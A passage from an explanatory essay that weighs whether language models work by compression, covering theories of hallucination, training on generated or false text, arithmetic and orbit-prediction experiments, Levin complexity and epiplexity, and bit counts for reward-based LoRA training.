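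generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (valid answers / wrong answers) − miscalibration,

where the ratio compares the largest number of valid answers to any prompt with the smallest number of wrong ones. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10 per cent of the test set and wrong answers far outnumber right ones, at least about 20 per cent of its output must be wrong. They also show why ordinary training should make miscalibration small. If it were large, simply scaling up or down the probabilities above the threshold would lower the log loss.

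A second theorem deals with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text consists of 100 million questions with answers, and 20 per cent of them are answered questions that occur only once. Then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, any calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most about 20.1 per cent. So a model with enough memory need make hardly any errors beyond those that are unavoidable because facts are missing from its training text.

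### Why post-trained models still guess

These theorems don't make hallucination inevitable, because a developer can give up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could push a language model toward saying "I don't know" too, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this.

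Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this grading, while the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose that each question state a penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is 9 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent. A model that is 80 per cent sure would lose a point on average by guessing.

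The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. That fits their explanation, but one model's answers to one question are hardly a test of it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical".

### Where the two explanations disagree

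The limited-memory explanation and the statistical one make different predictions in at least three situations.

| Situation | Limited memory | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model trains on the same text | Fewer errors on facts the text repeats | The minimum error rate stays the same if the model is calibrated |
| A fact appears once in the text | A small model loses it, but a large enough one could keep it | The model may keep it, but the number of such facts shows how many others are missing |
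| Post-training rewards "I don't know" | The model still confuses some falsehoods with facts, or refuses to state some facts | The model can stop hallucinating by giving up calibration |

Pan and colleagues' biography experiments favour the limited-memory explanation for errors about facts that the training text repeats. The statistical explanation has some support for errors about facts that appear only once. Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the share of such facts in the training data of simple word-count models and small transformers, and hallucination increased with that share, as the explanation predicts.

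The evidence about abstaining is harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. This doesn't show which cause OpenAI removed, since a new model differs from the old one in size, training text and post-training. Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that a model must become less calibrated to reach a lower error rate, and GPT-4 did become less calibrated after reinforcement learning. But this was measured on multiple-choice questions, where the model doesn't have to invent an answer.

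A more direct test would let a model search its own training text. The search could supply any fact that the weights had no room for, but not facts that were never in the text. If errors on repeated facts then disappeared, limited storage would be the likely cause. Kalai and Vempala similarly say that limited capacity would justify consulting a database built only from the training data.

A lack of facts or storage doesn't explain errors about information in the prompt. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three D's in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model, got the correct answer of one by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues classify this as a "poor model" error. Their framework also covers models that are too limited to represent the right answer. For instance, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't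 determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind".

In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial networks of linked items. After prolonged training on frequently used routes, a model could shorten a chain such as David to John to Kim to a direct link from David to Kim, though the network didn't link them directly. They call this error "path compression", but the term doesn't refer to storage.

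### Why a shortage of memory might produce confident errors

A model short of memory could just forget facts, so the limited-memory explanation must also cover why the model asserts falsehoods instead. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, point out that earlier compression accounts don't explain this. They study a task in which a model receives a statement and gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the statement is on a fixed list of known facts. Everything not on the list counts as false, so the model doesn't need to reserve probability for facts it hasn't seen. This removes the cause of error in Kalai and Vempala's theorem.

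Their theorem covers arbitrary facts that are rare among all plausible statements. The minimum memory per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the confidence scores the model gives to facts and those it gives to other statements. When log loss measures the errors in these scores, there is one best solution. The model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false statements a confidence of 0, but it gives a fraction *q* of them exactly the same confidence as the facts, where

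*q* = 2^(−bits of memory per fact).

A simple filter shows why. Suppose a program computes a 10-bit code from each true statement and stores it in a slot that the statement also determines. To judge a new statement, it computes the slot and code and checks whether the stored code matches. True statements always match, but about one in 1,024 false statements also matches by chance. The program has no record that would distinguish these from true statements. Raising the confidence threshold can't help, because both get the same score.

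A model can accept an enormous number of false statements. If 10,000 of the possible 13-digit numbers are genuine and a model uses 10 bits for each, it will accept about 10 billion false numbers, or a million for every genuine one. Recording the list exactly would take about 31 bits per number.

Guo and Li also work out what happens if the model is allowed to reject some true statements. By their formula, a model that uses 10 bits per fact and rejects a tenth of the facts can lower its rate of false acceptance from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 3,170. So refusing to answer reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. The memory needed to reject all plausible false statements and still accept some facts grows without limit as the number of those false statements does.

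This answers the question about confidence, but the log loss in the theorem applies to judgements of true or false, while base models are trained to predict next tokens. A base model that has lost a birthday can keep its next-token loss low by spreading its probability over many dates. The theorem is more relevant to a chatbot that has to decide whether to answer or say "I don't know", because the chatbot must separate the people it has facts about from those it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues' database can do that because it has enough memory for its fixed list of questions.

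Guo and Li tested whether trained networks come close to the theoretical optimum. They trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave most other strings low scores, but scored a visible share as high as the real ones. In a network with 15,145 weights, the scores required only about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates. Guo and Li estimate the effective memory at close to 2 bits per weight, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li. With one weight per string, 2 bits would mean accepting about a quarter of false strings. When training put more emphasis on recognizing the real strings, false acceptances rose sharply. When it put little emphasis on them, the scores for both kinds of string spread out, which the theorem doesn't predict.

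They also trained a pretrained language model, Qwen3.5-2B, to recognize 10,000 numbers, either random ones or the ISBNs of real books. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones. Across twelve runs, the information in the scores was 14 to 22 per cent above the minimum. Pretraining made learning much faster but brought the model no closer to that minimum, even for real ISBNs. The added weights stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, so counting trainable weights would greatly overstate the memory available for a particular set of facts.

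All these networks were trained with the same true-or-false loss that the theorem assumes. The experiments show that limited memory can cause confident errors in real networks, but they don't show how many of a chatbot's errors have this cause.

### When the training text contains falsehoods

Models also repeat errors that appear in their training text. A compression account might predict that they will repeat unrelated errors less than systematic ones. A correct rule for arithmetic is short, while unrelated errors each need a separate entry. A model biased towards short descriptions should therefore tend to produce answers that follow the correct rule, unless the errors also follow a simple rule.

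Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested this with small transformers trained on worked mathematics problems, half of them solved correctly. For each new problem, he compared the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. When the errors in the training text were random, his smallest model gave the correct solution the higher probability in 83.1 per cent of cases. When the errors all followed one false rule for each type of problem, this advantage disappeared. Increasing the number of false rules from one to ten raised the figure from 46.6 to 88.3 per cent. Krestnikov took this as support for the idea that falsehoods are at a disadvantage when they take longer to describe.

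The comparison was flawed because a model can appear to prefer the truth merely because wrong answers are more varied. If half of the training text gives the correct answer and the other half is divided equally among ten wrong answers, a model that only matches those frequencies will give the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong answer 5 per cent.

In a later version of the paper, retitled *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov compares the correct answer with all the wrong answers that the error generator can produce. For a model with 86 million weights, the correct answer had 59.0 per cent of the probability, although it won 77.6 per cent of the one-to-one comparisons. In one of his two main sets of training texts, smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer by the new measure. The preference also didn't increase with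 the description length of the false system, and he withdraws his claim that it does. He writes that compression "remains an interpretation rather than a measured quantity".

Whether the model could predict the wrong answer did matter. In one experiment, models with 474 million weights trained on problems in which half the solutions were wrong. They gave the correct answer 54.9 per cent of the probability when the generator had chosen the wrong answer at random from a set of possibilities, but 43.4 per cent when a digit in the problem had determined the choice. Krestnikov notes that a predictable error also takes less memory to store, so a preference for compressible rules could still explain the result. The experiment can't separate predictability from compressibility, or rule out that the models trained on predictable errors had learned the correct mathematics less well.

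One finding that survived the new measurements is that, in nearly all the experiments, models didn't filter out a false rule that the text applied consistently. Their preference depended instead on how often the rule appeared. When a consistent false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72 per cent of comparisons, and when it supplied 80 per cent, the model preferred it in 90 per cent. The loss-only account predicts this, because reproducing the frequencies in the training text minimizes log loss.

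### Would a company train on the output?

Chiang's essay proposes a practical test of the comparison to lossy compression. Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it blurrier, so if a chatbot's text is a blurry copy of the Web, companies should avoid training new models on it. He predicted that OpenAI would try to keep such text out of GPT-4's training data and said that this would support his analogy. He also wrote that if a company were willing to train a new model on such text, that should give us confidence in the text's quality.

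Repeated copying can cause the damage he expected. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. The text got worse over the generations, with rare content disappearing first, which they call *model collapse*.

But collapse doesn't require limited storage. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model with unlimited memory reproduces every frequency perfectly. A sample of 1,000 generated documents will omit the fact about 37 per cent of the time. If the next model trains only on a sample that omits it, the fact can't come back. This loss comes from sampling, so model collapse is weak evidence that the weights hold a blurry copy.

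Model collapse also depends on discarding the original text. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models got progressively worse when generated text replaced the old data, but that adding it to the old data prevented collapse. This contradicts the most alarming reading of Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, that training on generated text inevitably causes collapse, but it doesn't show that generated text is as useful as the same amount of new human text.

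Companies have since made generated text a regular part of training. Microsoft used large amounts of it for phi-4, a small model released in December 2024, and reported that phi-4 did better on science and mathematics questions than GPT-4o, which had generated much of that text. ByteDance also used artificial instruction examples for Seed-OSS. Models now meet Chiang's criterion, if it is read literally.

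The criterion doesn't test a model's unaided output, though. Developers give the generating model real documents to work from, check its answers and discard the bad ones. These steps add information that the model's weights may not contain, whereas repeatedly saving a JPEG adds none. They work best for material that someone can check, such as mathematics and code. Phi-4's developers reported that it still sometimes invented biographies when asked about plausible names, and attributed its factual hallucinations to its small size.

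## Whether compression explains reasoning

Defenders of the compression account use it to explain both what models get right and what they get wrong. Their boldest claim is that a good enough compressor has to learn to reason, and their usual example is addition.

### A rule against a table

According to one argument, if language models compress their training text, they should learn general rules, and a model that has learned enough of them can reason. For example, a table of all the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. The largest sum, 1,998, fits into 11 bits, so the table takes 11 million bits, or about 1.4 megabytes. A program that adds numbers column by column takes perhaps 1,000 bits, so it is shorter than a list of the sums in the training text once there are more than about 91 different ones (1,000 divided by 11). The program also gives the right answer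 to sums that the text doesn't contain.

We can infer from low loss that a network has learned the rule for addition only if there is a strong bias toward simple solutions, because log loss doesn't count the bits needed to store a table of answers. Once training has covered all million sums, a network that has stored them and a network that adds both give every answer a probability close to 1, so their losses are equal. Before that point, the adding network has a lower loss on sums that weren't in the training data. But gradient descent only adjusts the weights to fit the current batch, and storing those sums lowers the loss on them as much as learning the rule does. A large model also has room for the table, so a lack of space wouldn't force it to learn the rule. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, the table would fit into about 3 million weights, and GPT-3 had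 175 billion.

### GPT-3 and carrying the 1

Chiang gave a version of this argument in his 2023 essay. He imagined a file containing a million examples of arithmetic and wrote that the best way to compress it would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. He then used GPT-3 as evidence that language models don't derive these principles. GPT-3 almost always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but its accuracy fell to 10 per cent with five-digit numbers. Its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1, although the Web contains explanations of carrying. Chiang concluded that GPT-3 had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

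His diagnosis fits the accuracy figure for long numbers. Addition without carrying gives the right answer only if no column other than the leftmost adds up to more than 9. Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55 per cent of the time, so a program that never carried would get about 9 per cent of five-digit additions right (0.55⁴). But it would get only 55 per cent of two-digit additions right, so GPT-3 would have needed another method for those, such as reproducing sums from its training data. If this guess about GPT-3 is right, it compressed arithmetic poorly, because a table of the 8,100 two-digit additions takes about 65,000 bits, many times more than the complete rule.

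GPT-3 dates from 2020, and newer models do such sums easily. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes training a model on problems from mathematics competitions. The model has 8 billion weights, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3.

The compression account didn't predict this improvement, because it would have fitted either outcome. Chiang's essay already contains an explanation for failure at addition, that the model is a blurry copy of its training text, and one for success, that the model has compressed the text well enough to find the rule. A stricter version of the account predicts that a model will find the rule once storing it takes less space than storing the sums. That happens after 91 sums, and the Web contains far more than 91, so GPT-3 should have found the rule. It didn't, and the success of later models doesn't show that the prediction was right, because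 they differ from GPT-3 in much more than how well they compress text. Developers also train them with rewards, let them write out intermediate steps and often let them run code.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Planetary motion allows a more controlled test, because physicists know the short rule and can simulate as much data as they like. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, leaving out the planets' pull on one another. They recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, turned the coordinates into tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. Its predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen had an R² score above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

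The program behind these data is short. It needs starting conditions, a method for moving the planets step by step, and Newton's law of gravitation, which makes the force between two bodies proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the transformer relied on this law, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. A model that already worked with forces should need few examples. But after being given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the transformer still predicted the rest poorly.

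The team then trained it on the forces in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its output. The search found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*)), where *m* is the mass of one of the bodies. Three left out the distance. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from its output every time.

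The test may be harder than it looks. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the positions contain very little information about that mass. The comparison model received the masses directly. The missing mass information can't be the whole explanation, however, because the force also depends on distance, which the positions do show.

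More importantly, predicting these orbits doesn't require forces. Since the simulated planets don't disturb one another, each follows an ellipse, and a program based on Kepler's ellipses would predict their positions about as well as one based on Newton's law. Both programs are short, so a preference for short descriptions of the positions would do little to favour Newton's law, although only Newton's law also gives the forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed and, in its subtitle, credits inductive biases with guiding such models. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier project that recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network whose design already contained Newton's laws of motion, so the designers supplied much of the simplicity.

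The same paper comes close to comparing networks at equal loss. The researchers trained five types of network on the random moves of a walker on a line with five positions. After training, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, which suggests that they had all learned the task about equally well. The researchers then trained them on small invented tasks whose answer depended only on the walker's position. A network that tracks the position should give the same answer for any two routes that end in the same place. On a measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.483 and an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.782.

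In the board game Othello, the networks tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed the right legal moves. The loss-only account explains this easily, since next-token training rewards whatever helps a network predict moves. The argument about rules and tables would have led us to expect the networks to represent the board itself, which compactly summarizes everything that matters in the game so far.

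### Asking for the program

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write the shortest Python program that outputs a given sequence of numbers. An example in the paper shows how this differs from predicting the sequence. The example sequence has 74 one-byte numbers, or 592 bits, and consists largely of runs such as 110, 113, 116. Gzip can't shorten it. Encoding it with a language model's predictions takes 416 bits. The model predicts each run well after a few numbers, but it can't predict where one run will stop and another start, and the first number of one new run takes 11 bits. A program in a small language designed for such sequences takes 320 bits, and it describes a run of more than twenty numbers in 24 of them.

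The main test used 128-byte sequences from recorded speech, human DNA and Wikipedia, along with synthetic sequences generated by random programs in the small language. The table gives the percentage of programs that reproduced the sequence exactly. The researchers trained SeqCoder-8B on pairs of synthetic sequences and the programs that generated them.

| Data | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | SeqCoder-8B |
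|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 35.6 | 69.5 | 0.0 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0 | 36.4 | 0.1 |
| Speech, main features only | 29.6 | 83.8 | 0.1 |
| DNA | 24.8 | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| Text | 6.5 | 54.2 | 0.0 |
| Synthetic | 33.3 | 44.7 | 92.5 |

A program that lists the numbers is always correct, so a model could have scored 100 per cent without finding any pattern. In the samples the researchers read, more than 95 per cent of the correct programs for natural data repeated the input in some form. On the synthetic sequences, which follow simple rules, only about 20 per cent did. But even there, GPT-4o's correct programs were on average 1.65 times as long as the gzipped sequence. This is partly because Yoran and colleagues used gzip to encode the programs too, and gzip isn't designed for short pieces of Python. SeqCoder's programs, encoded with a scheme made for its small language, averaged 0.56 times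 the length of the gzipped sequence, but its training didn't help on natural data.

OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did about as well as GPT-4o. All these models date from 2024, and in the main test they couldn't run their programs and correct them, which many current systems can do. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what models can do now. They do show that a model can be good at one kind of compression and bad at another, since language models from the same period can encode text in very few bits by predicting it. The test also concerns the programs a model can write, which may have little to do with how briefly its own weights can be described.

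Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, tested language models' predictions directly. Solomonoff's ideal predictor mixes the forecasts of many programs. A mixture that gives one member a weight of one tenth never needs more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits beyond what that member needs on its own. The researchers chose as that member a simple code based only on how often each symbol has occurred so far. They gave 26 versions of language models sequences of digits from a fixed class of programs. After 24 symbols, the best model used 4.5 bits more than the counting code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

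Over 256 symbols, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, which is what a mixture would do if it gave the counting code a smaller weight. Other models kept falling further behind, which no mixture containing the counting code could do indefinitely. The models had at most 35 billion weights, often stored at low precision, and they assigned some probability to symbols that couldn't occur in the sequences. Zenil and colleagues also promote a rival approach based on explicit programs. Their general claim that log loss alone doesn't favour shorter programs is sound even without the experiment.

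### The time a program takes

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an output. It ignores how long the program runs, so by this measure reasoning contributes almost nothing. A program for perfect chess could be short, because it only has to try every possible continuation, but it would take too long to run in practice. Similarly, once an arithmetic problem and a short program for arithmetic are given, the answer adds close to zero bits, however long the calculation takes.

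Suppose a model that has to answer at once gives the right answer a probability of 1/8, so the answer takes 3 bits to encode. If the model first writes 50 tokens of working, at 0.2 bits each, and then gives the answer a probability of 0.99, the answer takes almost no bits but the working takes 10, so the chain of thought makes the encoded text longer. The sender could leave out the working and let the receiver's copy of the model regenerate it, if both fix the random choices in advance. The code would then be very short, but decoding would take more computing. Reasoning can therefore save bits but take more time, and a measure that counts only bits can't show when the saving justifies the extra time.

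*Levin complexity*, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin, charges for both. For a given string, it is the smallest value that any program printing the string can achieve for

length of the program in bits + log₂ (number of steps it runs).

Each doubling of a program's running time adds one bit to its score, and lower scores are better. A 100-bit program that runs for 2⁶⁰ steps scores 160. A 140-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps scores 150, which is better even though the program is longer.

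Levin complexity accounts for the time it takes to run a program but not the time it takes to find one. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random key, of 128 bits for example, into a million bits that look random. Anyone who has the key can reproduce the output quickly, so both its Kolmogorov and Levin complexity are low. An observer without the key can't distinguish the output from coin tosses in a reasonable time.

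*From Entropy to Epiplexity* therefore defines information relative to an observer with limited computing. It considers only programs that can generate data and calculate probabilities within T steps. Among these it picks the program P that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂ (1 / P(X)),

where X is the data. This is a two-part code with a time limit. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that such an observer can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which covers everything that looks random to the observer. The paper proves that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly the highest possible time-bounded entropy for any observer limited to polynomial time, and almost no epiplexity. In the example, an ordinary entropy of 128 bits becomes a time-bounded entropy of about a million. The proof assumes that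 secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

### When a model can afford the short rule

The paper's experiments use *cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, a rule replaces each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so 8 bits specify a rule. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The models quickly learned to do this for rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving slowly on rule 54 as they extracted more structure. The three rules have equally short descriptions, so the length of the shortest program can't explain why some were harder to learn than others.

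In a further experiment with rule 54, some transformers had to predict the final row directly, while others wrote out the rows in between, much as a reasoning model writes a chain of thought. With little compute, the direct models did better. With more compute, their descriptions grew longer, probably because they learned more of the automaton's recurring patterns and what happens when those patterns collide. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step models suddenly overtook them, and both the total code length and the epiplexity fell sharply. The step-by-step models had probably learned the short rule and were applying it row by row. The researchers infer this from the drop in code length and did not identify the rule inside the network.

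This suggests that the argument about addition left out a condition, which is that a learner will use a short rule only if it can do the computing the rule requires. A transformer does a fixed amount of computing for each token, and people write numbers from left to right, so a model that answers at once has to produce the first digit before it has worked through the carries. For example, 12,345 + 87,654 is 99,999, but 12,345 + 87,655 is 100,000, so changing the last digit of the problem changes the first digit of the answer. Writing out the steps spreads the carries over many tokens. On this view, GPT-3's failure may have had as much to do with computing as with compression. The researchers caution that cases like rule 54, where more computing reveals something simpler, are uncommon. With natural data, they expect more computing to reveal more structure.

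Predicting data can also require reasoning that wasn't used to produce it. The paper quotes Sutskever's example of a detective story. A model that can predict the murderer's name when the detective is about to reveal it must have worked out who did it, whereas the author may have chosen a murderer first and then written the clues. The researchers built a simple equivalent by hiding some starting cells of a rule-30 automaton and having a model predict the row four steps later. Generating the row is easy because the program has every starting cell, but the model has to work out which values of the hidden cells are consistent with the part of the row it has already read. The models learned to do this, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

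This is good evidence that next-token training can produce something like inference. But the loss-only account can explain it, because in such cases a model can't reach a low loss without making the inference. Epiplexity adds a measure of how much the model had to learn to do so.

In the paper's chess experiment, the researchers trained models on records of games with either the moves or the final board first. The board-first text was harder to predict, so those models had a higher loss and compressed their training text less well, but their estimated epiplexity was higher. After further training, they solved chess puzzles about as well as the moves-first models and were much better at judging which side had the advantage. A simpler possible explanation for the better judging is that the task involves reading a board, which only the board-first models had practised. The researchers say that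 high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, since what a model has learned may be irrelevant to it.

### A chain of thought as a shorter document

*Thinking as Compression* (2026) presents reasoning as compression of the material in the prompt. A model receives a question and a long document, and writes a chain of thought within a length limit. A second model answers the question from the chain of thought alone. The researchers trained the first model on 3,000 examples, rewarding it when the second model answered correctly and the chain of thought stayed within the limit.

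They tested the method on four sets of questions about long documents, using the F1 score, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. With Llama 3.1 8B and a chain of thought a quarter as long as the document, the method averaged 70.1 out of 100, while the best rival method for shortening documents scored 53.0. With a chain of thought an eighth as long as the document, the method still averaged 70.0. A model that read the whole document scored 55.6.

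Ordinary compression can't make a document more informative. The improvement is possible because the first model knows the question and works out much of the answer. The researchers gave no reward to chains of thought that their filter flagged for stating the answer outright, but it's hard to define what counts as stating the answer. One of their examples asks when someone launched an advertising campaign, and the chain of thought includes the date. In these tests, reasoning selects and combines the parts of a document that matter for a question, which makes it lossy compression in a reasonable sense. But this has no bearing on whether the model learned to reason by compressing its training text. The description also doesn't fit a short question such as 12,345 + 87,655, where the chain of thought is longer than the problem.

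### Training by reward

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. This training maximizes the average reward instead of minimizing the code length of a text.

Coding theory can still come in through a penalty that many developers add to keep the model close to its starting point. They maximize

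average reward − β × divergence of the new model from the old one,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in bits. The best solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by 2^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In 2022, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues pointed out that this has the form of Bayesian updating. The old model is the prior, and the reward takes the place of the evidence.

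Suppose the old model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If β is 0.5, the correct answer's weight is multiplied by 2², or 4, and its probability rises to 31 per cent. If β is 0.2, the factor is 32 and the probability rises to 78 per cent. The new model's divergence from the old one is then about 1.9 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for a model that is always right.

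On this view, pretraining contributes to reasoning by determining how probable each line of argument is before any rewards arrive. If the old model gives a correct proof a probability of one in a million, making that proof certain takes a divergence of about 20 bits. If the probability is zero, no reward can raise it. But the formula describes only the ideal result of training with the penalty, which actual training may not reach, and the objective Thinking Machines Lab gives for its own experiments has no such penalty.

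### Counting the bits in a reward

"LoRA Without Regret" contains the kind of prediction that the compression account usually lacks. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to train a large model further with less compute. The original weights stay fixed. For each large table of weights, training adjusts two much smaller tables, whose product is added to the original. The *rank* determines how many numbers the smaller tables contain. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million weights, but an update of rank 1 needs only 8,192 numbers.

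The prediction comes from counting how much a model can learn from each attempt at a problem. When a model trains on a written solution, it can learn from every token. When the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, it gets at most 1 bit per attempt, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long. Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 update, the smallest LoRA allows, has about 3 million adjustable numbers when applied to all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B. It should be enough if each number can hold about a tenth of a bit.

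Guo and Li's figure of 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added weight gives a rough check on this last step, although it comes from a different model and task. At that rate, 3 million numbers would hold 510,000 to 810,000 bits, still more than the rewards supply.

The results agreed with the prediction. On two sets of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the same peak accuracy with rank-1 updates as with training that adjusted all its weights, within the noise of such training. With Qwen3 8B and a larger, harder set of problems, training progressed almost identically at every rank tested. Both kinds of training also led the model to write longer chains of thought, in which it checked its work and went back to correct mistakes.

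In the experiments with written examples, by contrast, updates of low rank kept pace with full training at first and then fell behind, and lower ranks fell behind sooner. We would expect this if the small updates were running out of capacity. Success also depended on the learning rate, which had to be about ten times higher than in full training, and on which layers were updated. Updates to only the attention layers, one part of the transformer, did worse than updates to other layers with about the same number of adjustable weights.

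Thinking Machines Lab extends the argument to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from 5.3 million rewarded attempts. Those attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, so the company predicts that a low-rank LoRA update could reproduce the result. Pretraining supplies information at a much higher rate. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage for each token of its training text, using rough guesses about its size and assuming about 30 bits per weight. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, the estimate would fall to about 0.4. Both figures are far above the 0.0002 bits per token that a 5,000-token attempt supplies when it earns a single bit.

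Unlike most claims about compression, this bit count gave a number in advance, and the experiments could have contradicted it. It measures the information in the rewards and the capacity of the update, so its success doesn't show that the model reasons because it compressed its training text.

The bit count also doesn't establish that the rewards taught the model no mathematics and merely brought out methods the base model already had. If a rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, then 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes) has room for 320 rules of that length. To find out whether the rewards taught new methods or made old ones more probable, researchers would have to check how often the base model used those methods before the rewards began.
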